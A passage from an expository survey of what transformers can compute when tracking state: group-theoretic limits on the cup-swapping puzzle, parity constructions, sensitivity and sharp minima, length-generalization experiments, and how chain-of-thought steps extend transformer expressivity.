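Four cups have 24 arrangements, and the puzzle breaks down into three counters of length two and one of length three (2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24). Five cups have 120 arrangements, and the puzzle breaks down into one counter of length two and a system called A5, which consists of the 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps. A5 is a simple group, so it can't be broken down further. Because A5 isn't a counter, the five-cup puzzle isn't solvable.

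### What each kind of transformer can track

Theorists compare the softmax attention of real models with idealized versions. These include hard attention, which uses a single position, and averaging hard attention, which spreads its weight equally over the positions tied for the highest score.

The models also differ in precision. Besides log precision, theorists consider fixed precision, which uses the same number of bits at every text length, and mixed precision, which is fixed except in the sums inside attention.

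| Attention | Precision | What one pass can track at every length | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Fixed | Exactly the write-once level | Proved, but some rounding rules allow more |
| Softmax | Mixed | All of write-once and part of overwrite | Proved |
| Hard, single position | Fixed | Exactly the overwrite level | Proved for models without position vectors |
| Softmax | Log | At most the solvable level | Assumes TC0 ≠ NC1; exact level unknown |
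| Averaging hard | Log | Exactly the solvable level | Reaching it is proved; going no further assumes TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Averaging hard, depth growing with log *n* | Log | The general level | Proved |

*Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) gives the result for fixed-precision softmax. To count something, attention has to spread its weight over the whole text, but at fixed precision only a limited number of positions can share that weight.

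With two layers, such a model can still tell whether something has ever happened, at every input length and even if it has happened more than *N* times. The first layer checks for earlier matches, which works until there are too many. The second layer attends only to the matching positions where the first layer still worked, and there are never more than *N* of these.

Rounding also affects counting. A common 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256. A running total that grows by ones therefore stops at 256, whereas adding the ones in groups first could give a larger total.

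*A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) analyzes attention as a computer would calculate it, from left to right and with rounding. Attention divides the weighted sum of the values by the sum of the weights. Because of rounding, new tokens can stop changing the denominator while they still change the numerator. This gives the model an extra kind of memory, which can let it reach up to the whole overwrite level if the layers can pass information to each other freely.

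What hard attention can compute depends on how it breaks ties. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) proves the result in the table ("star-free" is another name for the overwrite level). But *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) cites a later result that hard attention reaches only the write-once level if ties always go to the leftmost position. Tracking a variable that can change requires finding its latest write, and leftmost attention finds the earliest.

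Softmax has trouble finding the latest write for a different reason. In the StateBench paper, averaging hard attention finds it by adding to each score a bonus between 0 and 1 that rises with position. In a long text, neighboring positions have nearly equal bonuses. Hard attention still selects the highest score, but softmax gives nearly equal scores nearly equal weights, so it blends the last several writes together.

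This is one way to see why mixed-precision softmax can't handle every overwrite task. But it can determine whether a text contains more a's than b's, as Yang, Veseli and colleagues point out. That task isn't on any of the four levels, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit. So the levels don't rank everything transformers can do.

### Parity, step by step

Parity, the light-switch problem, shows how much depends on these assumptions. Take the list 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, where each 1 is a flip. A transformer can solve it in three steps:

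1. It attends evenly to all five positions, which gives the average, 3/5.
2. It multiplies the average by the number of positions, which gives the count, 3.
3. It tests whether the count is odd.

The second step needs information about position because the average alone is ambiguous. Six flips in ten positions also give an average of 0.6, but six is even. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, describe an even simpler case, in which every entry is 1 and the model has no position vectors. The model then computes the same vector at every position, so it can't distinguish a list of odd length from one of even length. It fails even on very short lists, regardless of the model's size.

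The third step is hard because the right answer switches between "even" and "odd" as the count rises, and a standard feedforward network needs more units for each extra switch. Liu and colleagues solve parity with a single layer, but its feedforward network has to grow in proportion to the length of the list. A network with a periodic function such as sine would avoid this growth.

A transformer can use the same weights at every length by treating its positions as a lookup table. The number of flips never exceeds the number of positions, so if there are three flips, there is a position numbered 3. Earlier layers label every position as odd or even, and the last position attends to position 3 and copies its label.

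Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, build such labels for division by any whole number. Each position finds the nearest multiple of that number at or before it, which gives the quotient. It then counts the earlier positions with the same quotient, which gives the remainder. For division by two, positions 2 and 3 both have the quotient 1, so position 3 gets the remainder 1 and is odd. The whole procedure, including the lookup, takes seven layers.

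The StateBench paper extends this to counters of any prime length, with eight layers in total. The running total can exceed the number of positions. For example, 100 updates that each add 4 to a counter of length five give a total of 400. The model therefore counts the updates of each size separately. In this example, it divides the count of 100 by five, which leaves a remainder of 0, and then multiplies that remainder by 4.

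Other constructions need fewer layers. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, solve parity with two layers, but their position vectors depend on the length of the list. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) removes this dependence but uses three layers. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) gives a four-layer version that also works when each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones, as in a language model.

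Nowak and colleagues prove that transformers with fixed precision and no position vectors can't compute parity at any depth or width. Their method doesn't cover models with position vectors, in which the same update can have different effects at different places in the text. Whether transformers can compute parity therefore depends on the details of the model.

### Combining updates in pairs

For solvable systems, a fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of any length, but that number can be large. In the StateBench construction, each memory cell takes one layer and each counter takes eight. The four-cup puzzle has four counters, so it takes 32 layers. Liu and colleagues give a general upper limit proportional to *Q*² log *Q*, where *Q* is the number of states.

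Special cases can need much less depth. For example, a person in a corridor with a wall at each end might follow the commands "left" and "right", staying put when a wall is in the way. Liu and colleagues track the person's position with two layers, whatever the length of the corridor, by finding the last time the person was at a wall.

The five-cup puzzle has no fixed-depth solution if TC0 ≠ NC1, but it has one whose depth grows very slowly. The key is that the grouping of the updates doesn't matter, even though their order does. In the four-swap example from the beginning, the model can work on both halves of the list at once:

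| Ball starts under | After swaps 1 and 2 | After swaps 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cup 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Cup 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Cup 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Cup 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Cup 5 | 2 | 2 |

The middle column shows the combined effect of the first pair. The second pair exchanges the contents of cups 3 and 4 and of cups 1 and 5, which the model can work out without knowing where any ball is. Applying these exchanges to the middle column gives the last column. The result is the same as before, with the contents of cups 2 and 5 exchanged, and those of cups 3 and 4 exchanged.

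Combining *n* updates by repeated pairing takes log2 *n* rounds, rounded up, so the circuit for the cup puzzle handles 1,024 swaps in ten rounds. The method works for any system with finitely many states, because each round only has to look up the combined effect of each pair of updates.

Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can do this with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the length. They call an exact solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the number of updates. But their construction needs different weights for each length, and Merrill and Sabharwal question whether a standard transformer could implement it.

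Merrill and Sabharwal's own version uses one set of weights for all lengths. It repeats a block of eight layers once per round and adds nine more layers at the end. If each layer can have its own weights, chosen for a particular maximum length, fewer layers are enough:

layers = 4 × (rounds of pairing) + 5

| Updates | Rounds | Layers, separate weights | Layers, repeated block |
|---|---|---|---|
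| 64 | 6 | 29 | 57 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 45 | 89 |
| 32,768 | 15 | 65 | 129 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 85 | 169 |

The repeated block needs more layers because each position has to work out in every round whether it takes part.

For short lists, pairing can need fewer layers than a fixed-depth method. The four-cup puzzle takes 32 layers with counters for a list of any length, but 29 with pairing if the list has at most 64 updates.

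A wider model could combine more updates per round. Combining them in groups of four instead of pairs would process 1,024 swaps in five rounds instead of ten, but the lookup table would grow from 14,400 rows to 120^4, or about 207 million. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that width can't fully replace depth, because a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the length. In six-layer models they trained on A5, doubling the width extended the length the models could handle by only about seven updates.

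### What the theorem allows at practical lengths

Merrill and Sabharwal's formula also works in reverse, because a standard transformer with a given number of layers can carry out a limited number of rounds. With 32 layers, it can track any finite system through 64 updates. With 60 layers the limit rises to 8,192, and with 80 it rises to 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 instead of 64 and 440,000 instead of 262,144, because it leaves out the rounding up.)

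These numbers assume that each update is a single token. Ordinary text uses several tokens per update, but the model can treat the extra ones as updates that do nothing. If each swap takes eight tokens, 1,024 swaps fill 8,192 positions. Pairing then needs 57 layers, plus at least one more to assemble each swap from its tokens.

The minimum depth may be much lower than the formula gives, since the formula describes one construction and Merrill and Sabharwal don't prove that no shallower one exists. According to the line they fitted to their training results, 24 layers were enough for about 300 updates at 95% accuracy, whereas the construction guarantees only 16 updates at that depth. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the trained models, unlike the construction, made some errors.

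The theorem shows only that, if TC0 ≠ NC1, the number of layers must grow without limit as the lists get longer. It doesn't show that the number must grow as fast as the logarithm of the list length, or that 1,024 swaps need more than a few layers.

Claims about what a model of a given depth can do need the same caution. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that a transformer with 32 layers can tell whether a path joins two points in a network of up to 128 points, and that one with 80 layers can do so for up to about 2.1 billion points. They call such limits practically unbounded. But for a network of *n* points, the construction also needs *n*³ blank tokens as working space, which is about 2 million tokens for 128 points and about 10^28 for 2.1 billion. The length of the text therefore becomes the limit long before the depth does.

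Some tasks appear to need far more depth. Under another standard conjecture, logarithmic depth isn't enough for the general form of the RELIC grammar task.

The constructions for the cups show that suitable weights exist, but not that any language model has them. A general-purpose model also needs its layers for other work on the text. Still, if a 60-layer model loses track of a hundred swaps in a single pass, the theorem can't explain the failure, because a model that deep could be built to track thousands.

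## What trained transformers learn in place of step-by-step updating

Training adjusts a transformer's weights only to reduce errors on the training lists. Several methods can give the same answers on those lists but different answers on longer ones. When researchers train transformers on state tracking and examine their internal computations, they mostly find methods that combine many updates in parallel. These methods tend to stop working at or somewhat beyond the longest training length.

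### Two methods for combining rearrangements

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on the cup puzzle with three and with five objects. Each example was a sequence of 100 random rearrangements, and the model had to give the state after each one. Each version had a million sequences, and the researchers kept a tenth of them for analysis. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small 12-layer model pretrained on ordinary text.

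The models consistently learned one of two methods. The first is pairwise combination. In each round, every position merges its own result with the result from an earlier position, and the distance between the two doubles from one round to the next. For a list of four swaps, each position then holds the combined effect of these swaps:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
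| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| After one round | 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 |
| After two rounds | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |

This is close to the pairing method from the theory, except that every position takes part in every round, so the model computes the state after each update, not just the final state. A list of 100 updates takes seven rounds.

The second method adds a filter. Any given rearrangement can be made with an even number of swaps or an odd number, but never both. Four swaps therefore cannot produce 60 of the 120 arrangements of five cups, such as the one in which only cups 2 and 5 have changed places. A model can compute whether the total is even or odd by counting the odd updates, as in the light-switch problem, and it can do this for all positions at once in its early layers. It then uses pairwise combination to choose among the remaining arrangements.

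It is less clear how the models carry out the second stage. With three objects, their internal vectors for the six arrangements form a triangular prism, with the three even arrangements at one end and the three odd ones at the other. With five objects, the structure is messier, and the vectors cluster by the position of the first object. Li and colleagues suspect that this stage relies partly on memorized cases or rules of thumb.

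No model showed any sign of working through the updates one at a time, and none used the fixed-depth method that exists for three objects.

### Evidence from inside the models

Some of the evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from a model's internal vectors. If a model combines updates in pairs, the number of positions whose state a probe can read should roughly double with each round. Li and colleagues saw this kind of growth in all the models. In some of them, a second probe could also read from an early layer whether the total effect of the updates was even or odd. In the three-object version, the state probe gave the right arrangement a probability of about one third at that stage. Three of the six possible arrangements are even and three are odd, so this is the probability expected if the model had only ruled out the three that didn't match.

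A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses, so the researchers intervened in the computation. They ran a model on one list and then on a copy with a different first update, which changed the final state. During the second run, they replaced the vectors at the first *t* positions of one layer with those from the first run, and checked whether the model gave the first run's answer. Replacing a few positions was enough in early layers, but the number needed grew exponentially with depth, because the effect of the first update had already spread to later positions.

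Models with the filter behaved differently when the changed update made an even total odd. In that case, replacing some of the positions in the middle layers restored only part of the original answer, because the model had already computed "odd" from the altered list.

These models also had attention heads that attended mainly to odd updates. In the five-object version, the clearest such head gave significantly more attention to odd updates at 84% of the list lengths tested. In models without the filter, the highest figure was 6%. Li and colleagues note that all these patterns are necessary signs of the two methods but don't prove that the models use them, and that the models may also use other features.

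Both kinds of model were nearly perfect up to about the training length and then failed abruptly. Models that used only pairwise combination generally stayed accurate on longer lists. In models with the filter, the even-or-odd part of the answer stayed correct on longer lists than the full state did, so the second stage failed first.

The difference also appeared when the researchers trained models on progressively longer lists. All five models mastered lists of 25 updates. At that point, the two that later used only pairwise combination could also handle lists of 50, but the three that learned the filter could not.

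Sometimes the order of the training examples alone determined which method a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods. Pythia models tended to learn pairwise combination if they had first trained on ordinary text, and the filter if they started from random weights. Model size made little difference. Two models with the same design and the same score on the training task can therefore differ in how well they handle longer lists.

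### Why these methods fail on longer lists

Seven rounds of pairing cover at most 128 updates, so for a list of 200, the final position would miss the first 72. An eighth round would include them, but it wouldn't help a model while it trains on lists of 100. This can't be the whole explanation, because some models failed before 128 updates.

To test what happens to a method based on counting, Liu and colleagues first trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 update systems, using lists of 100 updates. The best of 20 runs reached more than 99% accuracy on every system, including the five-cup puzzle. Each model trained on at most a million lists, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so memorization can't explain these scores. But training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell again as training continued.

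For the light switch, each entry in a training list had a 50% chance of being a flip. When the researchers changed this percentage in the test, accuracy fell, even though the lists didn't get longer. They think the model counts the flips and then converts the count to "odd" or "even", which it has to learn separately for different counts. Some counts almost never occur in training. For example, fewer than one in a thousand random lists of 100 entries have more than 65 flips. As this explanation predicts, the models made more mistakes on lists with unusual counts.

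Longer lists cause the same problem, because a random list of 200 entries has about 100 flips. They also contain position numbers the model has never seen. To separate the two effects, Liu and colleagues randomly shifted the position numbers during training so that the model saw every position number used in the test. This helped with longer lists but did not make the model reliable, and removing position information gave similar results.

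An LSTM, an older recurrent network that updates an internal state at each token, made no errors in any of these tests. A model that updates the switch one step at a time needs to handle only two states, "on" and "off", and both appear in almost every training list. The transformer instead depends on a count that grows with the length of the list, so its method is reliable only for counts that appeared in training.

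### Sensitivity and sharp minima

Parity is also hard for transformers to learn because every entry affects the answer. The sensitivity of a question on a given input is the number of entries that would each change the answer if flipped. For the list 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, three questions with the answer "yes" have very different sensitivities:

| Question | Sensitivity for this list | Average for lists of *n* entries |
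|---|---|---|
| Is the number of ones odd? | 5 | *n* |
| Are there more ones than zeros? | 3 | about 0.8 × √*n* |
| Is the first entry a one? | 1 | 1 |

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that a transformer can answer a highly sensitive question about long inputs only if its weights are set very precisely. When attention spreads over *n* entries, flipping one of them changes the average by only about 1/*n*. For parity, that change must reverse the answer, so the model has to magnify it.

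Large weights can do some of the magnifying. The rest has to come from layer normalization, a step that rescales each vector to a standard size. It magnifies small differences greatly when the numbers in the vector are almost equal. The proof shows that

*C* × (average squared magnification) ≥ (average sensitivity) / √(*n* log *n*) − *H*/*n*

Here *C* grows with the size of the weights, and *H* is the number of attention heads per layer. For parity, the right-hand side grows almost as fast as √*n*, so the weights or the magnification must keep growing as the lists get longer. The right-hand side doesn't grow for the majority question in the second row.

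Extreme magnification works only if the numbers in the vector stay almost equal, and even a slight change to the weights can disturb this. Suppose the model's two possible answers are −1 and 1, and we change all the weights by a very small random amount. On long enough inputs, the average squared change in the output is at least

(average sensitivity) / *n* − (a term that shrinks exponentially with the model's width)

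For parity, the lower bound on the squared change in the output is close to 1, however small the change in the weights. An output that fell to 0, halfway between the two answers, would have a squared change of 1. For majority, the bound approaches zero as the inputs get longer, so it doesn't imply that the model must be fragile.

A minimum is a set of weights at which the training error is lowest, and it is sharp if small changes to the weights greatly increase the error. Sharp minima take up very little of the space of possible weights, so training is unlikely to find them. The result also affects length generalization, because a model can get close enough to the exact solution for parity to be right on short lists, but any remaining error in its weights will, on average, make it fail on long enough ones.

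Hahn and Rofin trained small transformers on lists of 4 to 30 entries. For parity, the minima became steadily sharper as the lists got longer. The minima for majority and two other tasks less sensitive than parity were far less sharp and changed little with length. In 39 successful runs on parity with lists of 25 entries, sharpness rose at the same point in training as the error dropped.

The theorem describes the possible solutions, not the training process, so it doesn't prove that training must fail. It applies to inputs of growing length and to encoders, in which each position can attend to both earlier and later ones. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether language models, which can attend only to earlier positions, have different limits.

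Sensitivity can't explain every failure. One task is to work out from a list of button presses whether a lamp with separate "on" and "off" buttons ends up on. Only the last press matters, so changing one entry in a long list usually doesn't change the answer. Transformers still have trouble with this task on lists longer than those in training.

### Which tasks carry over to longer inputs

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives one account of both the light switch and the lamp. It uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose operations a transformer can carry out in the same way at every input length. A C-RASP program can check which token is at a position and count the positions so far that meet a condition. It can also add, subtract and compare these counts, and combine yes-or-no results. The paper's version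 can also refer to nearby positions and to repeating patterns of positions, such as every second one.

One task that passes is to decide whether an "a" has ever come directly before a "b". The program has four steps:

1. At each position, count whether the token just before it is an "a", which gives 0 or 1.
2. Mark the position if it holds a "b" and that count is 1.
3. Count the marked positions so far.
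4. Answer "yes" if there is at least one.

Huang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program can track whether a lamp with separate "on" and "off" buttons is lit. The presses "on, off, on" leave it on and "on, on, off" leave it off, although both sequences contain two "on" presses and one "off" press, so the program has to know which press came last. If the presses always alternated, starting with "on", comparing the two counts would be enough. Huang and colleagues also prove that no C-RASP program can compute parity.

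If a program does exist, their main theorem guarantees length generalization for an idealized learner. This learner looks at every input of up to *n*/2 tokens and, from the transformers that get them all right, picks one that is almost as simple as possible, measured by the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights and how strongly distant positions interact. By the theorem, if *n* is large enough, the chosen transformer is also right on every input of up to *n* tokens.

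The proof works because only finitely many methods fall below a given level of complexity. Every wrong method makes a mistake at some length, so long enough training inputs rule out all of them. The theorem doesn't give that length, and real training neither covers every input nor searches for the simplest solution. The theorem also doesn't prove that transformers must fail on a task without a program.

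The experiments agree well with the theory. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 17 formal languages (sets of strings that follow some rule), using inputs of up to 50 tokens, and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The models generalized on all 13 languages that have a C-RASP program and failed on the 4 that don't. They could also copy longer strings when no token repeated, but had trouble when tokens did, as the theory predicts. The researchers chose the training settings partly by performance on inputs of up to 100 tokens, so only the results for inputs of 101 to 150 tokens are a fair test.

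Yang and colleagues have since found a procedure that decides whether a C-RASP program exists for any given system with a finite number of states. Such programs can handle every system at the write-once level but only some at the overwrite level, which includes the lamp. In one example, they compare strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" with strings built from "ab" and "aabb". The two tasks look almost the same, but transformers trained on them differed sharply in how well they handled longer strings.

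### Transformers trained on StateBench

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports a less favorable result from a larger experiment. It trained transformers with 275 million weights from scratch on problems with 8 to 256 updates, then tested them on problems with up to 64,000 updates. One version used rotary position encoding, a common method that makes attention depend on the distance between tokens, and the other used no position encoding.

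The transformer without position encoding and the one with rotary encoding both learned the training lengths well at the write-once and overwrite levels. The first lost accuracy as soon as the lists were longer than those in training, while the second's accuracy stayed high up to about ten times the training length, or roughly 2,500 updates. Neither generalized fully at the solvable level. At the general level, which includes swaps, neither fully learned even the training lengths. Recurrent models trained on the same data did much better.

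The failure at the write-once level is surprising, because C-RASP can express every problem at that level. In these problems, every later assignment repeats the variable's original value, so the model only has to find that value in the text. The difficulty may come more from the length of the text than from changing state.

One possible cause is that standard transformers don't multiply attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, whereas Huang and colleagues' theory does. If one token's score is 10 points higher than all the others, softmax gives it 92% of the attention in a text of 2,000 tokens but only 2% in a text of a million tokens, about the length of the longest StateBench problems. The StateBench experiment didn't test this explanation.

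The transformers trained by Liu, Li and their colleagues received the correct state after every update during training, whereas the StateBench models saw only the final one. This may help explain why the former learned the five-cup puzzle despite the failure on swaps in StateBench. When Liu and colleagues hid some of the intermediate states during training, transformers often failed to find a good solution once too few were left, while the LSTM remained accurate. Liu and colleagues also reported the best of many runs.

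The StateBench paper estimates a problem's sensitivity as the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could alter the final result. The median was 0.08 for the write-once and overwrite levels and about 0.75 for the other two. At the general level, models did worse on more sensitive problems. Training on less sensitive problems first helped transformers with rotary encoding slightly, and only on lists within the training lengths.

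### How much training data transformers need

If transformers fail mainly on lengths they haven't seen, a developer could try to include every length in the training data. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) measured how much data that would take. It compared a six-layer transformer with two single-layer recurrent networks, an LSTM and a Dense-SSM. The Dense-SSM updates its state by multiplying it by a matrix that depends on the current token.

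For each task, they searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs learned to solve new lists of the same lengths almost perfectly. The study took more than 200,000 training runs. The table shows how many training lists the models needed for lists of up to 20 updates:

| Task and training signal | Transformer | LSTM | Dense-SSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light switch, final state only | Not learned | 64 | 38 |
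| Light switch, state after every update | 2,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Counter of length five, state after every update | 2 million | 80 | 10 |

A model that learns one reusable update rule should need fewer lists when the lists are longer, because longer lists contain more intermediate states to learn from. The LSTM followed this pattern on the counter of length five. When all lists were the same length, it needed 95 lists of 5 updates but only 31 lists of 30. The transformer needed 528 lists of 5 updates and 20,800 lists of 30.

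Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what each design encourages a model to learn. A recurrent network can't look back at earlier tokens, so it has to update its state as each new token arrives, using the same weights every time. A transformer can recompute the state from the whole text at each position, so training pushes it less strongly toward a single update rule.

To test this, they measured how much training on one length helps with others:

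sharing factor = (lists needed by separate models, one per length, added together) / (lists needed by one model for all lengths)

A factor of 3 means that a single model for all lengths needs a third as many lists as the separate models combined. A factor of 1 means that sharing a model across lengths saves no data. The recurrent networks had factors well above 1 when they trained on final states or on the state after each update. For transformers, the factor was about 1 or less. The lowest was 0.28, when the model wrote out all the intermediate states after reading the list. In that case, one model for all lengths needed about 3.6 times as much data as the separate models combined. The five-cup puzzle showed the same pattern.

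The sharing factor was also closely related to length generalization. On lists twice as long as any in training, the transformers scored close to chance in every setting, while the recurrent networks often scored perfectly in settings with high sharing factors.

All of these transformers were small and trained on a single artificial task. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that the same effect may contribute to the errors large language models make in long texts, but they did not test any large pretrained models. Their results show that covering every length can require a great deal of training, even for a task as simple as counting in fives.

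## How writing out intermediate steps changes the limit

The limit on the five-cup puzzle applies to a model that answers in a single pass. If the model writes down the new arrangement after every swap, as in the table at the beginning, its text stores the state. Each new arrangement then takes one small update, whether the list has four swaps or a million. There are 120 arrangements and 10 possible swaps, so a table with 1,200 entries covers every case, and a feedforward network can store it. Finding the next swap in a long list is harder.

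### How a fixed-depth transformer finds the next swap

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that a transformer of fixed depth can track any system with finitely many states if it writes about one token per update. In their proof, each state is a single token and a special marker opens the text. The model first writes the starting arrangement. After it has written *k* arrangements, it produces the next one as follows:

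1. An attention head at the latest arrangement spreads its weight evenly over the marker and the *k* − 1 earlier arrangements. The marker has the value 1 and the rest have the value 0, so the average is 1/*k*. Each swap in the input gets its own number in the same way, so the *k*th swap also has 1/*k*.
2. The model turns each fraction into the vector (1/*k*, 1, −1/*k*, −1), and layer normalization rescales it to length one. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the fractions are equal and less than 1 otherwise. Attention can therefore pick out the *k*th swap.
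3. The feedforward network looks up the result of applying that swap to the latest arrangement.

This works at every length with the same weights, but the proof uses averaging hard attention. When the model retrieves the 1,000th swap, the 999th scores only about half a trillionth lower, so softmax would blend the two, as it does when the model retrieves a variable's latest write. The proof also assumes that layer normalization can act on a selected part of a vector, a slight generalization of the usual design. A real model may use an easier method, such as copying each swap next to the new arrangement to keep track of its place in the list.

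### What different numbers of steps add

The gain depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input length *n*. At log precision, the results are:

| Written steps | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log *n* | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to *n* | Every finite-state system, including the five cups, and anything a Turing machine can do in time proportional to *n* |
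| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time (the class P) |

A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape.

Merrill and Sabharwal showed that with log *n* steps, a transformer can solve only problems that need very little memory. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, tightened this limit to TC0. Counting the possible chains helps show why so few steps don't help. For an input of 1,024 tokens, log *n* is 10, so if every written token is "yes" or "no", there are only 2^10 = 1,024 chains. A shallow circuit can test them all at once by checking whether the model would write each token after the ones before it. Exactly one chain passes, and it contains the answer. A larger vocabulary raises the number of chains, but it remains polynomial in *n*. With *n* steps there are exponentially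 many chains, so this method no longer works.

The result for linear time requires a way to handle states that are too large to write out repeatedly. A program might use a thousand variables but change only one at each step. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the model writes only the change. When it needs the value at a position on the tape, it searches its own text for the latest change to that position. It can therefore reconstruct the full state from the changes it has written.

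With polynomially many steps, a transformer can solve the general form of the RELIC grammar task, which it probably can't solve in a single pass. It still can't solve problems outside P, because an ordinary computer can simulate *t* written steps on an input of length *n* in time roughly proportional to *n*² + *t*². Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that if the number of steps is unlimited and the model's output determines when it stops, a transformer can carry out any computation a Turing machine can.

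Other proofs reach similar conclusions under different assumptions. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, showed that transformers of constant size can evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve systems of linear equations by writing out the derivation in ordinary mathematical notation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, assumed a fixed number of bits per value, as in real models, and proved that a transformer with *T* written steps can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can. With no written steps, or only log *n* of them, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC0, the class that fixed-depth circuits can solve without gates that count.

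Li, Liu and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks, including composing permutations and repeatedly squaring a number. On the three tasks thought to require many sequential operations, models that answered directly either needed many layers or failed. Models that wrote out intermediate steps succeeded unless they had very few layers.

The single-pass theorem doesn't limit a model that is allowed to write enough intermediate steps. If a reasoning model has room to write out every arrangement of the cups and still loses track of them, the theorem can't explain the failure. But Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their constructions don't show that a transformer can learn to use its steps effectively.

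### How many steps a model needs

Written steps take time and space, so it matters how short a chain can be. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some tasks the chain must grow in proportion to the input. The theorem covers fixed-depth transformers with single-position hard attention, and it applies to parity and to every finite-state task outside AC0, including the five cups. Unlike the limit on a single pass, it doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

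When an attention head reads one position at a time, the position it reads can depend on everything in the input, so the head doesn't always need many steps to take the whole input into account. For example, to check whether a list contains a zero, one head can read a zero directly if there is one, with no written steps.

The proof shows that this kind of search can't work for parity. Amiri and colleagues fix some entries in the list so that each vector in the transformer depends on only a few of the entries that are still free. For each written token, they then fix the few free entries it depends on, which determines the whole chain and the answer. If the chain is much shorter than the list, many entries are still free. Flipping any one of them changes the parity but not the transformer's answer, so the answer can't be correct both before and after the flip.

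In the worst case, a list twice as long needs a chain about twice as long. Suppose a list has 10,000 swaps, each swap takes eight tokens, and each written arrangement takes six. The input has 80,000 tokens and the full chain has 60,000, which would take ten minutes to generate at 100 tokens a second. The chain also roughly triples the number of pairs of positions each attention head has to compare, from 3.2 billion to 9.8 billion.

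The theorem doesn't rule out shortening the chain by a constant factor. When Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on parity lists of up to 500 entries, the models still succeeded if the chain contained only about every third running result, but not if it contained many fewer. A similar reduction would shorten the chain for the 10,000 swaps to about 20,000 tokens.

Tasks other than state tracking also need long chains. Multiplying two *N*-digit binary numbers takes a number of steps at least proportional to *N*. The school method takes about *N*² steps, but Amiri and colleagues give a chain based on the Fourier transform that takes about *N* log *N*. For 1,000-digit numbers, that is roughly 10,000 steps instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. Small transformers that learned this chain correctly multiplied numbers of up to 16 digits. Without the chain, they had the most trouble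 with the middle digits, which depend on more of the input than the digits at either end.

The steps also need to have content. Some researchers have let models write a row of dots before answering, which gives the models more positions to compute with. But because the dots are known in advance, the model could process them all at once, so they don't let it perform more operations in sequence. Under the same assumptions about attention, no polynomial number of dots is enough to compute parity. In the experiments, dots helped far less than running results, even when the dots far outnumbered the list entries.

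Real attention can average over many positions, so these lower bounds don't directly apply to it. They can't hold for parity, because the constructions described earlier need only a few layers and no written steps. But such solutions are hard to learn through training. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic transformer could learn a chain much shorter than the input. If it can't, developers who train models to reason more briefly will eventually reach a length below which accuracy must fall. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), a model can also match a written chain by repeating the same layers once for each step in the chain, without writing anything.

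### Learning which steps to write

Abbe and colleagues study what transformers can learn from scratch, with and without written steps. Their main example links 2*n* points into either one ring or two rings of *n* points each. The model receives the links in random order and has to predict whether two given points are on the same ring.

In the ring task, any *n* − 1 links are equally likely to appear in either case, so a model that uses fewer than *n* links can only guess. Abbe and colleagues define a task's globality degree as the smallest number of tokens that, together with how often each token occurs in the input, gives any useful information about the answer. For the ring task, it is at least *n*. With rings of seven points, a transformer with 10 million weights failed to learn the task from about 51 million examples. Larger models also needed far more training as *n* grew.

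They conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn a task from scratch if and only if the task's globality degree stays constant as the input grows. In support of the "only if" direction, they prove that, under technical assumptions about training, a transformer can't efficiently learn one version of the ring task with one or three rings. The difficulty is in learning the weights, since suitable ones exist. As described earlier, a 32-layer transformer can in principle find connections in networks of up to 128 points.

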